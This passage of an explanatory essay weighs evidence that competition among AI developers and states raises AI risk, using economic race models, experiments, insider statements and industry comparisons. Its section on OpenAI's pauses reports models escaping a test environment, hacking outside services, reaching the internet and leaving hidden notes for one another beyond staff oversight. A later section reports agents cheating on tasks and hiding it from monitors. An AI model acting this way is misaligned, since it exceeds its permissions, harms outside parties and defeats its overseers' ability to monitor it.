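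Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. When all abilities are public, the strongest team can be careful if it is far ahead, but it has to drop nearly all its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own ability, when enmity and μ are both low.

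Adding teams can lower the risk. If μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team loses a unit of speed for every unit of safety it adds, which is about the strongest form the second premise can take. Each team in their model also chooses only once, so it can't slow down to learn more or because it sees a rival slow down.

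### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers over time, during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

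In the model, if each developer spends 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows what developers would do if the danger were that high and they knew it. Because the 75% is an input, the model provides no evidence that AI is that dangerous.

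If one developer delayed for another month, it would collect its rewards a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25% (r, the monthly discount rate). It would also be less likely to win the prize, because each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and κ measures how much an early arrival counts. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

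Since the three developers start level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times as much as the rest of each company, so it makes up half of everything the three have at stake (π = 0.5). The lower chance of winning therefore reduces what the delayed developer expects to get by 2.5%, and discounting brings the total reduction to 2.75%.

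In return, the delay makes catastrophe less likely. Gan measures this in hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, added up over the whole period. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means an 11% probability of catastrophe.) Let V be the hazard saved if all three developers delay by a month. One developer that delays alone saves only a third of V, so V has to be at least three times 2.75%. For N developers, the condition is:

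V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three developers, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N−1)π is 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all three would delay together. Nobody's chance of winning would change, and each would enjoy the whole of V, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it saved 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the hurdle for a racing developer.

| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
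|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, but each developer counts its rivals' losses as its own** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No advantage in arriving early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule here is the one best for the three developers. Gan leaves out both the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else and the benefits customers would miss while they waited. So the developers would do better if something slowed them all down, even if they cared only about themselves.

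### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Gan splits this gap between the contest for the prize and the externality, which is each developer's disregard for its rivals' losses. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If developers already count their rivals' losses, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the contest lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the gap.

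The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm as a developer that counts all of it. Development would be far slower with either cause alone than with both.

The 91% figure is more relevant to the competition account, because removing the contest first matches the earlier definition of removing competition. The risk then falls by much more than half, so competition is a major cause in this scenario. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second. Removing it first lowers the risk from 25% to about 10%, which still narrowly passes the test.

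At lower levels of danger the result disappears. Once the probability at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to make developers go as fast as Gan assumes they do, and the contest has nothing left to explain. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. (The figure in the model should be higher than theirs, because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.)

The argument is also somewhat circular. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then picks the κ that would make them do so instead of measuring it. The model shows that if developers knowingly raced this hard through a period this dangerous, impatience and the externality couldn't explain why. The contest could explain it, but so could ambition. Real developers may also think the danger is much smaller, in which case they might go just as fast with no prize.

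### Delay helps only if someone learns from it

In Gan's model, delay reduces danger by giving safety research more time, but increases it by prolonging exposure to systems that are already dangerous. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. At racing speed, an extra month lowers the hazard by about 10.8% through what people learn and raises it by about 2.6% through longer exposure, and V is the difference between the two.

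If a delay brings no safety learning, it only adds exposure. Delay then makes matters worse at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The case against commercial haste therefore depends on assumptions about research as well as incentives. People who think alignment research is getting nowhere, or that it needs the most advanced models to make progress, have less reason to want a slower race.

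### What would slow the developers down

If a regulator made all three developers spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, moving fast would be less dangerous, so they would race harder. In Gan's run, capability research rises from 50% of computing power to all of the remaining 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it taught people 25% more, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but developers would speed up and the risk would end at 66%.

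Unilateral restraint does some good in this model. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Restraint by one developer achieved nothing in the game between Alder and Birch, but it helps here because each developer adds its own part of the danger. However, if one of three developers cuts back only slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as the rest of the company. If it is worth less than that, they speed up.

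In Gan's model, open publication would slow developers as much as a common rule would, provided all three published every discovery about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, and because each developer's research would advance all three, each would take into account the full danger of its own work. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also models only the danger of losing control of AI, but publishing everything would help people who want to misuse it.

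Audits without a speed limit do much less. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accept audits of their safety controls. The accord lets each company choose its own speed, so the hurdle for a month of delay stays at 8.3%. Audits can still lead to more safety effort, but the benefit is limited, as described above. The model doesn't cover how well auditors would spot a dangerous system, or what would happen if they could block its release.

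### More developers

Gan holds safety effort fixed to study speed, so the model can't show whether competition reduces safety effort. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let firms divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share devoted to speed and makes disaster more likely.

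They also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for whichever firm does it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so as long as others are racing, it may as well join in and hope to win. The head of a company can therefore sincerely warn about AI while still building it.

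Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than this critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in policies that reduce the number of competitors, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to be careful too.

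In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed total. Two developers would devote 11% to capability research and face a 53% risk. Three would devote 50% and face a 75% risk, and four would devote 95%, the maximum, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the same total danger is divided among the developers, however many there are. If each newcomer adds danger instead, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and each may go more slowly as others join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five developers.

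Most of the models therefore imply that more developers mean more danger, though they differ on whether each developer becomes more reckless. They don't cover the dangers of having very few developers, such as a monopolist's power.

### When firms pause without being made to

At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it very hard to make such an agreement enforceable. If they meant it, their companies are in a stag hunt. (It was an easy thing to say, since nobody was offering them the deal.)

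Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what would prevent such firms from pausing. In their model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and only advancing risks disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where pulling further ahead of a stationary rival is no longer worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

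The race also never stops earlier than a monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh find that the two stopping points are close together in several versions of the model. This counts against the competition account, because in those versions competition adds little to the danger that a single profit-seeking firm would create. Gan gets a very different answer, partly because his developers choose a speed at the start and stick to it. They can't respond to a rival's restraint, so none has a reason to slow down first.

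The firms' restraint in *Racing to Ruin* depends on transparency and trust. Both firms may race until disaster is certain if news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster news can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

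A later paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety improves at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. AI is dangerous only when it is more advanced than safety allows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races while its rival stands still, its profit growth rises by (1 − g)α.

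Take g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which makes these two numbers 0.5 and 1. The outcome depends on how they compare with the hazard, which the paper averages over the whole course of a race:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Both firms also earn more by racing than they would by holding back together, so they have no wish for a common rule. Any case for slowing them down has to rest on the harm to other people.
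- Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather hold back together, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. This is the stag hunt again.
- Above 1, holding back is an equilibrium and endless racing is not, because even against a rival that never slows down, the firm in front gains by easing off for a while.

The paper counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so firms that cared about anyone else would hold back more readily. Secrecy makes restraint less likely, because a firm that can hide a new model until it goes on sale can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint then survives only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. The paper suggests that firms could solve this by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

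This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then make a single choice, so a leader who learns that someone is close behind cuts its precautions. In the newer ones, firms learn whether a rival has held back and can still adjust their own behaviour. Evaluators inside a company would learn both how able it is and whether it is holding back. If they reported only whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, its rivals could match its restraint without learning how close it was to catching up.

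## How developers behave under competition

Models show what developers would do if the assumed payoffs were right. To learn whether people and companies really behave that way, we have to observe them, but we can't observe the same developer both with and without rivals, which would be the ideal comparison.

Weaker evidence can still help if we would expect it to look different when competition has little effect on developers. If a developer skips a test during a race but would have skipped it anyway, the skipped test is not evidence that competition mattered. So for each observation, it makes sense to ask what we would have expected to see if developers paid no attention to one another.

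### A race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play a racing game. They analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company and raced one other player. In every round, both chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

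Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe |
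|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 61 units | 59 units |
| **60%** | 56% | 27 units | 59 units |
| **90%** | 56% | 7 units | 59 units |

The shares exclude the first round, and the earnings are calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length. In the 10% group, two reckless players could expect slightly more than two careful ones, so they had little reason to hold back. In the 90% group, two reckless players could expect to lose nearly everything, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The temptation was that, against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, raising a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

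Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

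They then searched the data for what did predict Unsafe choices, and the strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. If players had ignored their rivals, the figure would have been 1. But the estimate depends on the statistical model. For players who had just chosen Safe, a fuller model gives 1.9, and the model registered in advance gives 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). These figures are correlations, since each move depends on everything both players have done so far.

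The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but this result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose it again.

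A bigger problem is that every player had a rival. The unsafe option paid more in each round whatever the other player did, so someone playing alone might have chosen it just as often. The experiment therefore can't show how much less careful competition made the players. It does suggest that people take more risks when a rival does.

The experiment is useful as evidence of a human tendency that the heads of companies probably share, but its percentages don't carry over to companies. The volunteers played for about £2 and couldn't talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a company that can pass most of the harm on to strangers has less reason to be careful. But a company also has lawyers, a reputation, months to think and engineers who may refuse to go along, all of which could make it more careful.

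### What insiders say

People who work for developers are much better placed to see why their companies hurry. 1,386 of them have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the United States government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to slow down later but don't ask anyone to slow down now, a distinction that The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also draws.

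*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people who had signed the frontier lab employees' open letter on its first day, 267 of them anonymously. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi names Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, and notes the absence of Elon Musk's xAI. He also cites an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (nearly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%).

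A company that wants to go fast has an obvious motive for blaming its rivals. By saying "We would stop if they did", it makes its own choice sound forced and leaves the next step to the government. According to Axios, Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording, and signing it commits a company to nothing. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complains that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cites OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

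The statement would therefore read much the same if competition were only a convenient excuse. Testimony is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up by offering it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to a race between his employer and OpenAI. But he doesn't treat the race as an excuse. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," which suggests that he thinks they could act otherwise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Saying this has no obvious commercial purpose.

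If fear of rivals were all that kept developers from being more cautious, they should welcome laws that bind their rivals too. A compulsory audit is such a law, so OpenAI's lobbying against one is evidence against its sincerity. The evidence is weak, because a company can object to a particular bill and still support common rules, and an audit doesn't make all developers move at the same pace.

In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) gave developers another chance to show that they meant it, by calling on them to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves at once, with outsiders to verify it. If they don't, they may have a legitimate reason, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of this law may lead developers to avoid even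 plainly beneficial cooperation on safety. A government could remove that reason by promising not to prosecute, and the developers' response would then show much more clearly whether they meant it.

Companies blame competition for their haste partly because outsiders find that explanation easy to believe, but it may still be true. It would be odd if so many people at rival companies had settled on the same wrong explanation of their own behaviour. Their testimony doesn't show how much of the haste would remain without rivals. Thezvi thinks developers spend far less on alignment than would serve even their own interests. If he is right, some of the haste is a mistake that ending competition wouldn't necessarily correct.

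Signatures are also weak evidence of how much danger people expect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be fatal, complains that the statement's wording is deliberately ambiguous. A reader can take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while a signatory may mean the replacement of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks a clearer statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

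### A clause about rivals

A company's internal rules are harder to dismiss as public relations, particularly when they include an awkward admission. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on models that could cause severe harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

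If OpenAI chose its safeguards by looking only at its own models, a rival's carelessness would give it no reason to relax them. An innocent explanation for relaxing them in response to a rival is that withholding a dangerous ability protects hardly anyone once it is on sale elsewhere. That may be true, but it only removes an objection to releasing the model. OpenAI would still need a reason to release it, and the obvious candidate is the business it would otherwise lose.

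The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expects pressure from less careful competitors, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever used the clause. The conditions, if OpenAI kept to them, would prevent it from lowering its safety standards as far as a rival might. OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has also changed a safety pledge.

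### When OpenAI stopped

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Separately, OpenAI found early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to both.

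OpenAI had first stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use internet-connected tools. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

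OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini's magazine that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lasting expense is closer monitoring, which increases the computing power used for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

A second pause followed in September, after an internal model briefly got onto the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Training restarted on 1 October, with no access to the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That makes six days from the announcement, or eleven from the escape itself if it took place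 on 20 September, the date in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). (KSL's report puts the escape on 2 September.)

So unilateral restraint does happen, and competition does not make it impossible. The more defensible claim is only that competition puts a developer that holds back at a disadvantage, and the details of the pauses fit that claim quite well. A developer with nothing to fear from rivals could have stopped everything until it had solved the problem. OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. Three weeks after the October restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

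In Gan's model of three racing developers, a half-month delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. Even a company racing as hard as the model assumes might accept that loss after a public disaster.

OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its framework committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level, lawmakers were pressing for action, and a company whose software breaks into other businesses has to worry about lawsuits and its own security. The pauses therefore show that a developer will hold back when a danger is visible and embarrassing, but they are much weaker evidence that one would hold back to protect strangers from a danger nobody has yet seen.

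The hack also made clear the cost of broader monitoring, which OpenAI had previously done without. The company had been monitoring only the work it considered most risky, and for months its agents left one another notes on a message board that the staff didn't know about. It is less clear whether competition explains this gap in monitoring. A monopolist might also have limited monitoring to save money, or failed to imagine that its agents would communicate this way.

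### Differences between developers

If competition forced every developer down to the same low standard, their models should misbehave about equally often. One way to check is to compare how often their AI agents cheat. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. An automated monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. On any measure of this kind, a model that hid its cheating well would look more honest than it was.

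Large differences between developers would show that each has a lot of freedom in how well its models behave. They would be weaker evidence of whether competition lowers standards across the board. Competition acts on all developers at once, and even if it lowered every developer's standards, they could still differ for other reasons. Comparing them therefore can't show how high the average standard would be without competition.

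Cheating is also a fault that customers notice. A business that asks an agent to fix its software doesn't want it to tamper with the test instead. To find out whether developers neglect dangers that don't hurt sales, someone would have to compare how developers handle a danger that no customer has encountered.

### Garages, airlines and hospitals

Other industries, unlike AI, have many similar firms facing different amounts of competition. Vehicle emissions testing comes closest to the situation the competition account describes. A driver wants a pass, the garage wants the driver to come back, and the people who breathe the fumes aren't party to the deal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose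 the customers whose cars they failed.

Pass rates rise with the number of local rivals, which suggests that competition makes a difference. Crowded markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, but the second finding makes competition a more convincing explanation, because it shows that competition hurt garages that were strict.

The evidence from airlines is more mixed. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small, which suggests that financial pressure can reduce safety. But the accident rate kept falling after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, even though competition became much fiercer. Better aircraft may have hidden some harm from competition, but that harm can't have been large enough to reverse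 the trend. The government let airlines compete on price but kept its safety rules, and a common rule for AI developers would do roughly the same.

Competition seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. A 2006 reform encouraged hospitals to compete for patients at fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had several hospitals to choose from with areas where they had few. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die, and their treatment cost no more.

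Competition appears to push firms towards whatever their customers want and can recognise. Hospital patients and airline passengers want safety, but the driver of a polluting car wants a lenient emissions test. Three industries are too few to prove a rule, and each has its own regulations, but the pattern fits the economics. We would therefore expect AI developers to behave like hospitals when the danger is something like an agent deleting a customer's files. We would expect them to behave more like garages when the danger is a small chance of global catastrophe, because each customer has little selfish reason to pay to reduce it.

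A garage loses nothing by passing a car that pollutes too much, though, while a developer would be harmed by a global catastrophe. Studies of garages can't show how much more careful that risk makes developers.

### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI out for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

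The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations took no extra precautions. Saeri and colleagues set a fairly low threshold for catastrophe of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society.

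With practical precautions in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks that the experts put above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power all stayed above that level. Based on these figures, the experts think precautions would cut the danger from competition by at least about 40%. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to intervene, and it fits poorly with the view that racing is inevitable.

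The experts ranked competition high, so they did not think the competition account was foolish. But nobody asked the panel how much risk would disappear without competition, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of that. The experts judged competition as one of 24 risks, although it mostly works by making other risks worse, and they judged competition between companies and between states together. High estimates were also common, with the experts giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

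Expert opinion isn't fully independent of the other evidence either. Many panellists have presumably read the same models of AI races as everyone else, and The Anh Han, who helped conceive the experiment with volunteers, is one of the study's many co-authors. Such a survey shows that informed people take the account seriously, but it adds little to their reasons for doing so.

### How strong the commercial premises are

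The observations support the premise about speed more than the other three commercial premises. OpenAI's delays and its 20% monitoring overhead show that safety work can take substantial time and resources, though nobody has published figures for most kinds of safety work. The garages support the premises about customers and outsiders, because they show competition rewarding firms for a harm that the customer doesn't bear. It remains uncertain whether arriving first is an advantage, but developers seem to believe that falling behind would do them great harm, and they act on that belief.

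Commercial competition therefore probably leads developers to take less care over catastrophic risks than they otherwise would. The case that careful developers lose out to careless ones is weaker, since OpenAI paused twice and was still able to release a major model between the pauses.

Nothing here measures how much of the risk comes from competition, so whether it is a major cause still depends on the models and on how hard alignment turns out to be. Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Fernández Domingos and Han could rerun their game with players who have no rival, which would show how often people choose Unsafe without competition. Developers may supply the rest. OpenAI expects to pause again. If competition keeps its pauses short, the next one should last longer if its rivals pause too.

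## Why rivalry between states could make AI more dangerous

If competition leads developers to take less care, a government can hold them all to the same rule, much as the United States let airlines compete on price but kept its safety rules. But no higher authority can do the same to governments, for example by fining the United States or China for racing to develop AI. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes that even the United Nations generally can't override its members on technology.

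The case that rivalry between states makes AI more dangerous adds three premises: advanced AI may bring a lasting military and economic advantage, neither state can be sure what the other is doing, and each may treat the other's precautions as a chance to get ahead.

### How large the prize is

According to Chatham House, the United States and China are competing mainly for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. A state could lose more in this race than a company would in a commercial one, because it might have to take orders from its enemy, while the staff of a bankrupt company can find other jobs.

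The political scientist James Fearon thinks this fear is exaggerated. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not let one state safely destroy another's nuclear weapons. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from any network. If so, even a state with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would endanger both the United States and China.

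But governments act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. The premise about the prize therefore only has to hold for what leaders expect to win, as it did for companies.

### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make others less secure. They respond in kind, and the first state is no safer than before. Knowing its rival's intentions might reassure a state, but it can see only the weapons, and intentions can change after the weapons are built.

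Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. Fortifications can't be used to invade another country, so a state can build them without alarming its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

AI may well be such a case. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), the model could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that their owners believed to be highly secure. Such a model can help an owner repair a network or an enemy break into it. Chinese officials who see an American agency using it can't tell whether the agency means to repair its own networks or break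 into theirs.

Safety work creates the same problem. Suppose the United States stopped training its most advanced models for six months to fix a fault. The Chinese government would have no reason to slow down if it didn't believe the pause was real, and if it did, it could use the six months to catch up. American officials can foresee both responses, which makes them less willing to pause.

Sarah Kreps concludes from this uncertainty that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the period before AGI arrives, when states know least about each other, is the most dangerous, so it would help to shorten it and be open about progress. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but states in a close race have strong reasons for secrecy, so they could easily speed up without being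 open.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states, with no companies involved, to be the first to use a new military technology successfully. One state starts ahead. In each round, the leader can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The laggard knows too little to have a well-understood version, so it can only wait or use its most powerful one. A powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states, such as an accidental nuclear war. States learn over time, and one that fully masters the technology can use it without danger.

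Winning takes no points from a state, a disaster takes 1 point, and losing takes e points, where e measures enmity. Because e is always less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Now suppose that scientists make the most powerful versions safer. This lowers the danger each time a state uses one, but it also makes states more willing to use them. Solving the model with the paper's own example numbers gives these probabilities that the race ends in disaster, provided the states settle on the safest behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon:

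| Chance of disaster when a state uses its most powerful version | Low enmity (e = 0.3) | High enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 4% | 8% |
| **25%** | 4% | 27% |
| **15%** | 16% | 16% |
| **5%** | 5% | 5% |

Between bitter enemies, cutting the danger of each use from 40% to 25% more than triples the total risk. At 40%, the laggard doesn't dare to gamble, so the leader can use its weaker version. At 25%, the laggard would gamble, so the leader uses its most powerful version to win before the laggard gets the chance. The leader then causes nearly all the disasters.

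Once both states are using their most powerful versions, neither can become more reckless, so every further improvement in safety lowers the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they are willing to use more dangerous technology. With low enmity, the first improvement in the table changes nothing, and the second, from 25% to 15%, raises the risk from 4% to 16%. Gan found a similar effect among companies, where better safety research led developers to speed up, but the risk in that model still fell.

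Enmity also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing waits until it has caught up before taking risks with safety, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If the laggard hates its rival and has some chance of winning, it takes those risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues suggest, for example, that if America developed a new weapon, Russia might sacrifice safety to match it, but Britain would be unlikely to.

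The model matters for American limits on selling advanced chips to China. If the two governments are bitter enemies, it implies that the worst policy might be to keep China only slightly behind, because China could still win by cutting corners on safety. But the model doesn't cover inspections or diplomacy, and nobody can measure enmity between real governments. Its most useful result may be that more enmity never makes a race safer, whereas better technology or a narrower gap can make it either safer or more dangerous.

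### How fear of a rival weakens regulation

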